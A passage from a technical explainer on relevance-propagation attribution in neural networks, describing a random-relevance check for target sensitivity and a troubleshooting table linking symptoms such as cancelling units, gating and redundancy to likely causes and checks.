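The method of Sixt and colleagues avoids the problem because it leaves the network unchanged. The analyst assigns random relevances to the last step's units, runs the backward pass, repeats this with other random values and compares the results at each earlier step. If the results at a step all point along the same line, in either direction, the ranking there no longer depends meaningfully on the target. The method uses the scores of intermediate neurons, which most of the literature has ignored, according to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations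 through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022).

### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance near zero, but ablation changes the target | The unit acts through a gate | Repeat the ablation with the gates held at their original values, then run a backward pass from the affected gate |
| Large positive and negative scores in one row, with a small sum | The unit's writes cancel | Compare signed and absolute sums, and subtract a matched prompt |
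| One unit at the top and another at the bottom, with similar absolute scores | Two units cancel each other | Ablate both together |
| The order changes with the stabilizer | A cell state or weighted sum is close to zero | Inspect the stored values and run the pass without division |
| The units' scores add up to much less than the target | Biases or the stabilizer absorb relevance | Give each its own row |
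| High relevance, but ablating the unit alone does nothing | Other units do the same work, or a backup takes over | Ablate groups, then rank again without the top unit |
| Many units with similar small scores | The feature is distributed | Compute the effective number of units and score a direction |
| The same unit ranks first for unrelated targets | The unit serves many outputs, or the rule is insensitive to the target | Inspect the readout weights, then pass random relevances back |
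| The ranking closely matches one by activation | The multiplier dominates | Divide each unit's relevance by its value |
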